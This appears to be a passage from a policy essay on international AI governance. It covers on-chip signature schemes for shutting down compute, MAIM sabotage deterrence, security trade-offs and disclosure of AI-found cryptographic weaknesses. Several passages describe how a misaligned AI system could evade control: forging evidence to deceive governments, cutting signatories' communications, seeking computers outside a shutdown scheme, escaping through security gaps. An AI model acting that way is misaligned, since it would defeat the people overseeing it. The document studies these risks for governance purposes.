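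Another safeguard is a baseline ruleset, which chips fall back on when their current rules expire. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a model they had judged safe. A hospital could keep using an approved model throughout a dispute between governments, which would make a refusal to sign less damaging and so less useful as a threat. Permanent approval is dangerous in a fast takeover, though, because nobody could withdraw it if the model turned out to be misaligned. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions.

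They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. This would prevent abusive new restrictions, but it would also prevent an emergency stop unless states started with very strict rules and relaxed them as they learned what was safe.

### How many signatures to require

A simple calculation shows how the number of signatures affects both kinds of mistake. Suppose that five parties can order a stop. Each approves a genuine emergency stop with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.05, and each decides independently. If a stop needs at least *k* signatures out of *n*, and each party signs with probability *p*, the chance that it goes ahead is

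P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parties from *n*.

| Signatures needed | Genuine stop goes ahead | Abusive stop goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.00003% |
| Any four | 92% | 0.003% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Any one | about 100% | 23% |
| Any three, when three parties vote as a bloc | 90% | 5% |
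| Any four, when three parties vote as a bloc | 89% | 0.49% |

Requiring all five parties to sign makes abuse almost impossible but blocks about four genuine stops in ten. Requiring three signatures works far better if the parties vote independently, but if three of them are allies who always vote together, that bloc can decide alone, and an abusive stop becomes more than forty times as likely. Requiring a fourth signature cuts that risk to about a tenth and barely affects genuine stops, because the bloc needs only one outsider to agree. States choosing a threshold should therefore count independent blocs rather than individual parties.

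The assumption of independence is also doubtful because all five governments might rely on the same intelligence, and a misaligned AI system could deceive them all with the same forged evidence. The party that owns the dangerous system may be much less willing to stop it. If that party's chance of approving falls to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.9, a genuine stop goes ahead only 20% of the time when all five must sign, but 96% of the time when any three are enough.

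Licensing reverses the count, because chips stop when parties refuse to sign. If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chips. With five parties, any one of them can stop the chips if all must sign, but all five must refuse if one signature is enough. Petrie and colleagues mention both arrangements. To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of a set of major states, so that disabling a country's chips would require a consensus among them. A state with one reliable ally in the group would be safe from coercion, but that ally could also keep a dangerous project running.

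### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

A quorum makes an abusive stop harder to order, but an approved order can still target a single country. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a pause that nobody could aim at one country. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so there would be no practical way to authorise one device without authorising them all. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record shared across many computers, so that the signatories could not pass them privately to friends.

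Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He would try legal liability for AI harms first, and he calls both measures temporary stopgaps because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. His hardware scheme leaves out consumer devices, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending it to them. He prefers hardware controls to a legal order because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe. He thinks export controls rest on the attitude that "we trust our side, but not the other side".

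The proposal differs from Petrie's licences, which the authoriser grants or refuses block by block and nobody can reuse. A signature that works on every chip can't be used to single out one rival, but owners can save it. A chip left unused in a warehouse might later run on signatures from weeks before the pause, unless it had a clock that kept time without outside power and couldn't be set back.

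Because a device needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop AI computing worldwide. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a genuine stop would go ahead 99.9% of the time and an abusive one 14% of the time. The 14% figure is probably too high here, because a government that pressed one of these bodies to refuse would lose the use of its own chips as well as its rival's. The scheme therefore relies less on the number of signatories than on the harm that coercion would do to whoever attempts it.

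A state that uses a worldwide shutdown to coerce a rival does itself serious harm only if it depends on the covered chips about as much as the rival does. Suppose one country has 1,000 units of AI compute, 90% of it on covered chips, and its rival has 400 units, half of it on covered chips. A worldwide stop would leave the first country with 100 units and the rival with 200. The rival could therefore take the lead by supporting a pause that treats every covered chip alike.

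### Hardware that rivals can trust

Rules about signatures protect nobody if the manufacturer has hidden another way into the chip. China suspected the H20 of having a hidden switch of this kind. Aarne and Petrie suggest open-source designs, or joint design work in which each side must justify every choice to the other. Blocs that distrust each other too much for that could use duplicate processors. Each bloc would make one of two processors with the same specification, everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A flaw one bloc hid in its own processor could not loosen the rules, because the other processor's output would not match.

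Each bloc would also build its own enclosure, one inside the other, to protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie think the project could still be viable if the overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10%. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, provided the blocs did not collude.

Duplication offers less protection against a hidden off-switch. A mismatch locks the device, so a bloc that could make its own processor give a wrong answer on command could stop the other bloc's chips. Inspections would reduce this danger. If inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, they have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 tampered ones, though they still have to spot the flaw. Customers would also receive devices at random, so a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to one country.

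### Silence, older chips and new factories

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if a signatory does not respond. If the chips stop, a cyberattack on one signatory could halt AI around the world, but if they keep running, a misaligned AI system could protect itself by cutting the signatories' communications.

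A stop may also come too late. Under Buterin's scheme, chips could run for up to a week after the last signatures. That is quicker than the month or so that the American government took in the Agent-4 story, but a system that expects to be stopped could spend the week looking for computers outside the scheme. Negotiations among rival signatories would add to the delay. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept vetoes more readily if these covered only chips for AI research and development, while chips that run finished models stayed on a baseline ruleset. This would limit the damage from a political dispute but do less against an escaped system, which needs only the chips that run finished models.

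None of these designs covers chips that people have already bought. Aarne and Petrie would use manufacturers' records to count those chips and would recall some for refitting. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because they expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice anyone assembling large numbers of them. They admit that a census could not rule out a secret government data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach wide coverage between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

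States that can make their own chips could leave by producing them without the device. Aarne and Petrie think this would be slow enough to give others time to react, and point out that no state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. That may change before the devices are ready. In 2023 only three companies, based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, made the most advanced processors, but China is investing heavily in its own industry. Assessments of its progress range from being years or decades behind to making chips that approach recent Western designs.

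### Whether states would join and stay

A state that is ahead in AI may see little reason to accept rules that others can veto. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that might persuade both leaders and laggards to join. A balance-of-power guarantee prevents any state from getting too far ahead, for example through caps on compute or an obligation to share the best models. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but commits it not to threaten other states' survival, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they keep most of the benefits of AI. Laggards have reason to doubt it, since they may be too weak to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appears.

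One of the balance-of-power options would give each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI compute. Aarne and Petrie expect laggards to pressure the leader to slow down or share technology by threatening to use this power. They do not expect the blocs to use it regularly. So they treat some of the coercion that a neutral design would prevent as useful, because it gives a weaker state a way to apply pressure without going to war.

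To judge whether an agreement would last, they model two states that each choose between keeping it and secretly breaking it. The value of keeping the agreement is 1, and the value of winning an AI race is *U*. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins a race that doesn't, both states do better by keeping it when

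*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first party to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

Rulesets do worse than verification in this model. If a state secretly found a way around the device under a ruleset, its rivals would remain bound, and it could refuse to sign any update that would free them, so its chance of winning might rise to 90%. With winning still worth 1.5, both states would then have to put the risk of catastrophe at 26% or more for the agreement to hold. Under verification alone, rivals could respond as soon as they detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases. Verification also gives governments no new power to switch off anyone's chips. However, it cannot stop a dangerous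 system, and if the agreement collapsed, every state would have unrestricted chips ready for a race.

The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it counts defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If a state valued life under a victorious rival at 0.5, the 74% limit would drop to 61%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this simplification and think their general conclusions would hold in a more realistic model.

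### Stopping only one's own systems

A state could avoid the danger of coercion by promising to stop only its own systems. Petrie and colleagues suggest making this promise believable through binding commitments, in which owners lock their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. The owners cannot undo the lock, and others can use the devices to verify that it is in place. Two rivals could take turns locking a small share of their chips, so neither risked much at any step. If each also promised to renew well before its commitment ran out, a failure to renew would give the other some warning.

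In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a broader promise, in which the United States would show that it will not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. They want to make a frightened rival less likely to take extreme preventive action. Such a promise addresses multipolar conflict more than a fast takeover, because a state can keep it and still lose control of its AI. Binding commitments would help more against a takeover if they kept a dangerous model from being trained, but neither kind of promise would affect copies that had escaped abroad.

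The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would instead give many states the power to stop AI anywhere. An international organisation would gather most of the computing used for frontier AI into a few sites. About 30% of member states could then switch off computing remotely, although the final threshold might be above half. The low threshold would stop a group of states from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to act. In the five-party example, 30% rounds up to two signatures. A genuine stop would then go ahead more than 99.9% of the time, and an abusive one would go ahead 2.3% of the time, or about 5% if three parties voted as a bloc. A large alliance might reach 30% without outside support, so the rule would protect its members much better than its rivals.

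The strategy also accounts for the possible capture of the organisation, or a state seizing the hardware on its territory. It would place the computing sites far from cities, so that as a last resort any state with the means could attack them with little loss of life. That threat works only if the sites remain vulnerable.

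## Sabotage deterrence needs exposed AI projects, while containment needs secure ones

A joint shutdown needs an agreement and, for the designs that are hardest to abuse, new hardware. Sabotage deterrence could start without either, because it relies on each state's existing ability to disable a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version in 2025 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Great powers would threaten to disable any project that seemed close to superintelligence, and since each would expect to lose such a project, none would start one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics and presents it as a way to delay the race for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

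### The premises of MAIM

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, are able and willing to disable it, and can convince its owner that they will.

To see a project in time, rivals need to know what to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. They expect a recursion to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that outsiders could tell when a project crosses this line. AI systems take over research gradually, and even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Barnett and Scher give a condition for stability that amounts to

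time to detect + time to respond < breakout time,

where breakout time is how long a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a rival takes three months to notice a project and one month to act, it cannot stop a project that breaks out in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja think disabling a project is feasible at present. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and most companies have lax security. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. In the tabletop exercises it describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat of sabotage will weaken as better algorithms and chips eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

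A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence has a strong motive to attack, because no promise made beforehand would bind the winner. But the rival might retaliate, and a state that can copy the leader's work may prefer to follow closely behind. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it succeeded, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Each step is more likely than not, but multiplying the three gives only about 25% for the whole sequence. These figures are one researcher's judgements.

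The last premise is that the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to give up its project. RAND critics quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tried would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. Refusing all talks while continuing to harden its sites would also reveal its intentions to others.

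### Security that rivals can get through

Deterrence by sabotage fails if rivals can't see a state's AI projects or can't get past their defences. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to keep their projects "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and to avoid hardening them in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not pursue level 5, the top of a cybersecurity scale for AI developers. In mid-2025, *Against racing to AGI* placed AI companies at levels 2 to 3 and described reaching levels 4 and 5 as a substantial challenge.

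Containment means keeping thieves from taking a model's weights and keeping a misaligned system from sending out copies of itself. To do this, a developer needs a network that intruders can't enter, few people with access and well-guarded buildings. According to Barnett and Scher, sabotage deterrence instead requires a compromise, with security good enough to stop terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere.

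Few levels of security would leave a project exposed to sabotage yet able to contain its AI, and in a fast takeover there may be none. A misaligned system as good at hacking as Agent-4 could probably escape through any gap that a foreign intelligence agency could use to get in. The agency could also copy the model's weights. Delaney notes that a state able to steal the leader's models has less to fear from falling behind, so theft might ease the rivalry. But it would also create a second place from which the system could escape.

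### Sorting the security measures

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because a thief has to get data out of a site, while a saboteur only has to stop the site from working.

| Measure | Against theft or escape | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting how much data can leave the site | Strong | None |
| Monitoring what the AI system does | Useful | Little |
| Keeping intruders out of the network | Strong | Strong against cyberattack |
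| Vetting staff and restricting access | Strong | Strong against insiders |
| Shielding the building from missiles | None | Strong |
| Spare power and duplicate sites | None; duplicates give thieves more targets | Strong |
| Hiding the site | Slight | Strong |

Two rivals could adopt the measures in the first two rows and give up those in the last three. Each would protect its weights closely but leave the building and its power supply exposed, so a power cut would stop a training run without giving anyone access to the model. Delaney also suggests remote sites, as in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, to make an attack less likely to start a war.

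Network security and staff controls are harder to divide between the two aims, because they are central to containment and also block the quieter forms of sabotage. If both states adopted them fully, each might have only missiles left to stop the other's project. *Against racing to AGI* calls that situation dangerously unstable, and it is one reason Delaney links weaker cybersecurity to a lower risk of military strikes. Protecting the weights while exposing the building therefore reduces the conflict between deterrence and containment partly by making the remaining threat more violent. It also leaves the power supply open to attack by anyone, including terrorists and states outside the arrangement.

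Visibility is easier to reconcile with security than vulnerability to sabotage is. If rivals learned what they needed from agreed inspections, a state could close its network to spies without seeming to hide a project. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that verification will eventually supplement espionage. An agreed shutdown could also replace some sabotage, though it would carry its own risk of coercion.

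In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller accepts that some of the conflict will remain: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he thinks many protective measures do little to frighten a rival because they add little power to attack. He considers the ability to trace covert attacks to their source plainly desirable. Frelinger and Mueller go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), where they seek stability by making the AI industry more resilient.

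The dispute is about whether protecting AI projects makes conflict less likely, which depends on what the defences protect. In the Cold War, submarines that could survive a first strike made war less likely because they protected each side's ability to retaliate. But in 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences because such defences might have let one side attack without fear of retaliation. Hardened data centres would be stabilising, as the submarines were, if AI is one important industry among many. But if whoever finishes first can dominate everyone else, they would be destabilising, as missile defences might have been.

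### Escalation and mistaken attacks

Even if AI projects are exposed, a state could attack the wrong target. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a state wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to conceal its work. The state fires missiles at the data centre and risks nuclear war.

Better information would make warnings about dangerous AI projects more reliable. Suppose that 5% of suspicious sites house a dangerous project, and that intelligence agencies flag 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 30% of the flagged sites would be dangerous. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 81% would be. A state that hides its sites to protect them from attack therefore makes a mistaken attack more likely.

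Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss red lines in advance and start with limited measures, so that a rival can back down before anyone resorts to missiles. The reply is fair as a comparison between deterrence and an open race, and *Against racing to AGI* itself leaves open which carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. But starting with limited measures doesn't help if good network security has made them ineffective.

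Deterrence may also both reduce and increase the risk of takeover. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it would buy time for safety research, but warns that states competing in this way may train AI systems to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage those systems to seek power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

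### The "suicide region"

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering an attack. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the loser of an AI race would have nothing comparable. His model has two identical players who must each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system or let the other go first. The winner takes a prize worth *V* after paying a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss *D*, whoever deployed it. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

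first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out of the choice between them. Going first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Yet going first still has a negative payoff when the expected prize is smaller than the cost and the expected catastrophe together. Tan calls the overlap the suicide region:

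*I* < *πV* < *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*.

For example, suppose the prize is 25, the cost 10, the chance of safety 80% and the loss from catastrophe 100. Going first is worth −10 and going second −20, so both players race, although each would get zero if neither deployed. Doubling the loss from catastrophe lowers the payoffs to −30 and −40, and both still race. In Tan's nuclear comparison, by contrast, a state that waits survives, so a worse war gives it more reason not to strike.

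Tan's model leaves out sabotage, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that a player who waits cannot stop the other. Suppose each player could stop the other's deployment with probability *s*, after the other had paid the cost. Going first would then be better only if (1 − *s*)*πV* exceeded *I*. In the example, the players would race if *s* were below 50% and wait if it were above. Sabotage could restrain them without a second strike, though this simple extension ignores the cost of sabotage and the danger of war. If hardening then cut the chance of successful sabotage from 75% to 25%, the race would resume.

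In Tan's account, a state with evidence that its rival is years from success can take its time over safety, but evidence that the rival is about to win may push the state to deploy an unsafe system first. Under MAIM, that state could sabotage the rival's project instead, provided the project was still vulnerable.

The assumption that the loser gets nothing can also be challenged. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI could not make its owner highly confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike, because submarines and mobile launchers would remain hard to find. A nuclear-armed loser could therefore still deter an invasion. In the numerical example, the suicide region disappears if the loser keeps 40% of the prize. But if Fearon is right, MAIM is also much weaker, because a state that can survive losing the race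 has less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre. Mueller cautions that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual capabilities.

### Agreements against hidden or hardened sites

Barnett and Scher want states to agree early not to develop AI in secret or in hardened sites. Their examples include a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and a register of where all AI chips are. They would rather have an international halt than sabotage deterrence, since states might still build a misaligned system for economic reasons even if they stopped fearing each other. But a halt also needs AI projects to be exposed, because states could not check that a project had stopped, or force it to stop, if they could not find or reach it.

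An early agreement would also be easier to keep. A chip register started while most chips are in known buildings can track them from there, but one started years later can't easily rule out a hidden stockpile. States would also have few bunkers to give up now, while later they would have to abandon sites they had built at great expense. MIRI makes a related argument for drawing red lines at an earlier stage of AI development, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, though the restrictions would delay some of AI's benefits.

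States would lose some protection under such agreements. A data centre outside a bunker is easier for any enemy to destroy, including one that never signed. If a register of chips leaked, thieves would know where to look, and an attacker might use it as a list of targets. A state could also lose ordinary computing in a war unrelated to AI.

How much the agreements would weaken containment depends on their terms. A ban on bunkers and secret locations could still let a developer seal its network, limit the data that leaves a site and keep most staff away from the weights. If the ban covered "hardening" in general, a rival could object to these measures too, and states would give up their best defences against an AI system trying to escape.

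## Secrecy for emergencies against openness for slow monitoring

Guards and sealed networks protect machines and model weights. In an emergency, governments may also want to keep information secret, such as what has gone wrong and how they plan to respond. People watching for a gradual loss of control need much of that information to be public.

### Why an emergency response may need secrecy

Publishing a weakness before others have repaired it lets attackers use it. A software update may end that danger within weeks. Weaknesses in the cryptography that keeps messages private and proves who sent them take much longer to fix, because every bank, ministry and equipment maker has to change its own systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems to newer standards, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency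 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Rivals can also benefit from what a government reveals. A state that announces it has switched off its military AI systems tells its enemies that its forces are weaker than usual. Rivals can also copy discoveries that are published or that companies guard badly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials feared China would steal American companies' work on breaking encryption.

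Public alarm about a weakness can cause losses even if nobody exploits it. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in December 2026 after official warnings about encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official assuring people that they did not need to hoard food. A misaligned AI system could also read published emergency plans and prepare for them.

Most of these reasons weaken with time. Once organisations have replaced a broken algorithm, its details are of little use to an attacker, except for reading messages recorded earlier. These reasons therefore justify delaying publication more than keeping the details secret permanently.

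### Why slow monitoring needs openness

A gradual loss of control shows up only as a trend across years and countries, so outsiders need to know how officials produced each figure. If a ministry stops counting AI decisions that an official approves with one click, its count of AI decisions may fall even as people's real influence shrinks.

Officials sometimes have reasons to hide bad news. Alberto Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used online supermarket prices to estimate inflation in five Latin American countries. His estimates roughly matched the official rates in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but his estimate for Argentina was nearly three times the official rate.

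Cavallo could catch the discrepancy because shops put their prices online, but nobody outside a company or an army can count the decisions that its AI systems make. A public record of AI's influence would therefore need enough underlying data for outsiders to test it, and the organisations with the most to hide may hold most of that data.

### How secrecy damages the record

Secrecy in emergencies leaves gaps in the public record. VandeHei reports that the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of the government's recent cooperation with the companies, which may well have made the public safer. But anyone who later tries to count how often a government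 found a model too dangerous to release will miss some cases and won't be able to tell how many.

If officials withhold some kinds of event more than others, the published figures can also show the wrong trend. Suppose serious AI incidents double from 100 to 200 a year, while the share that officials keep secret rises from 10% to 55%. The public record would show 90 incidents in both years, even if every published entry were accurate.

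*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a real example of selection. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

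Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring. Redactions can therefore change a reader's conclusions. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the omissions, and one review can't establish that companies usually withhold the less flattering examples.

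Secrecy also makes an agency's later reports less believable, even when they are true. A reader might think there is a 10% chance that something serious went wrong in a given year. If the reader believes the agency reports every serious event, a clean annual report lowers that estimate to zero. If the reader believes the agency hides half of them, a clean report lowers it only to about 5%. If the reader believes it hides nine in ten, the estimate falls only to about 9%.

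The European Commission had a milder version of this problem after an AI-assisted cyberattack that it detected in October 2026. On 20 November it had no evidence of a data breach, according to *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026). The same day, *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (Euronews, 2026) reported that employees were unhappy with how little they had heard. Four days later, the Commission had found that the attack exposed names and email addresses of users of its training site, according to *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026). The earlier statement may have been honest, since investigations take time, but people who already think an institution is keeping quiet are less likely to believe that.

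### The HAWK and December 2026 disclosures

In 2026 Anthropic published one discovery about weak cryptography in full and withheld the details of another. The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with an AI model, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described it on 28 July. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which means that a scheme meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times less work.

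HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had to replace any equipment, because no working system used HAWK. Publication also let outsiders check the result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that this kind of attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys.

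The second discovery affected cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, so organisations can move to something safer.

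Some people knew much earlier than others. In the summer, according to VandeHei, the companies began privately telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, about their unexpectedly fast progress. The NSA then asked them to pause this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites anonymous sources who say Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google since November. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirms that Cloudflare was also briefed but says he cannot give all the details.

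The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Britain's NCSC had heard about them from its American partner through classified channels, though Martin does not report when. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment. Martin, VandeHei and Caputo and colleagues mention no other foreign government that Washington told in advance.

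| | HAWK, July 2026 | Cryptography in use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems to repair | None | Many, around the world |
| Attack method | Published | Withheld |
| How outsiders can check it | By running the code | By trusting the companies and two governments |
| Main response | The designers withdrew the scheme within a day | Anthropic and OpenAI will switch their own systems by mid-2027; Britain keeps its 2030 timetable |

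Anthropic was secretive only when there was something to repair, which is what the case for temporary secrecy would recommend. The December secret held for months, which gave the government and the companies time to prepare a warning and point to a replacement. It also shows that a confidential emergency channel can work, at least between close allies. A government outside the channel learned only that American companies and agencies knew of weaknesses in cryptography it might be using. It could reasonably suspect them of exploiting those weaknesses, so secrecy that protects against criminals may make a rival government more nervous.

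The partial disclosure confused people who needed to act on it. On the same day that the NSA described a "significant threat", it and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because intelligence agencies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. But they did little to help organisations decide which systems to replace first. Prince advised people to suspect anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai also quotes, inferred from the official guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably the main problem and that RSA might be safe for now. If Valsorda was right, experts could work out much of what was withheld, while ordinary users were less able to do so.

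The secrecy has also slowed research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this one field. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two companies found the weaknesses independently, according to the joint statement, which supports part of his objection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. That may be sensible for the details of an attack, but it leaves open how long the government should have to decide.

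### Embargoes with a fixed end

Software researchers have a routine for limiting such delays, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, sets a deadline and publishes the flaw after it passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline, though it sometimes grants a short extension. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker usually gets only seven days.

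Disclosure deadlines seem to make software companies repair flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. This finding concerns publication itself rather than the threat of it, though a deadline works only because companies expect publication to follow. It also doesn't show whether the benefit of faster repairs outweighs the harm from attacks that publication makes possible.

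The Spectre and Meltdown flaws let programs on most modern processors read data they should not have been able to see. Researchers told Intel about them in June 2017, and the many companies involved planned to keep them under embargo until 9 January 2018, but journalists worked out enough to force publication on 3 January. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some customers, including Chinese technology companies, before it told the US government. The order of disclosure would matter even more in an embargo among states, because anyone told early can prepare for the weakness or exploit it.

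A 90-day embargo works badly for weaknesses in cryptography because they take years to repair. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody leaks the details or discovers them independently. The chance that the details stay secret for *t* months is then 0.9^*t*, which is 73% for three months, 28% for a year and less than 1% for four years. An embargo lasting until the NCSC's 2030 deadline would probably fail, but one ending in March 2027 would expose most organisations before they had finished their repairs.

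Cryptographic agility would allow a shorter embargo by making repairs faster, whichever algorithm fails next. Agile systems let their owners swap one algorithm for another without redesigning everything else. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls agility the real measure of readiness after the December warning.

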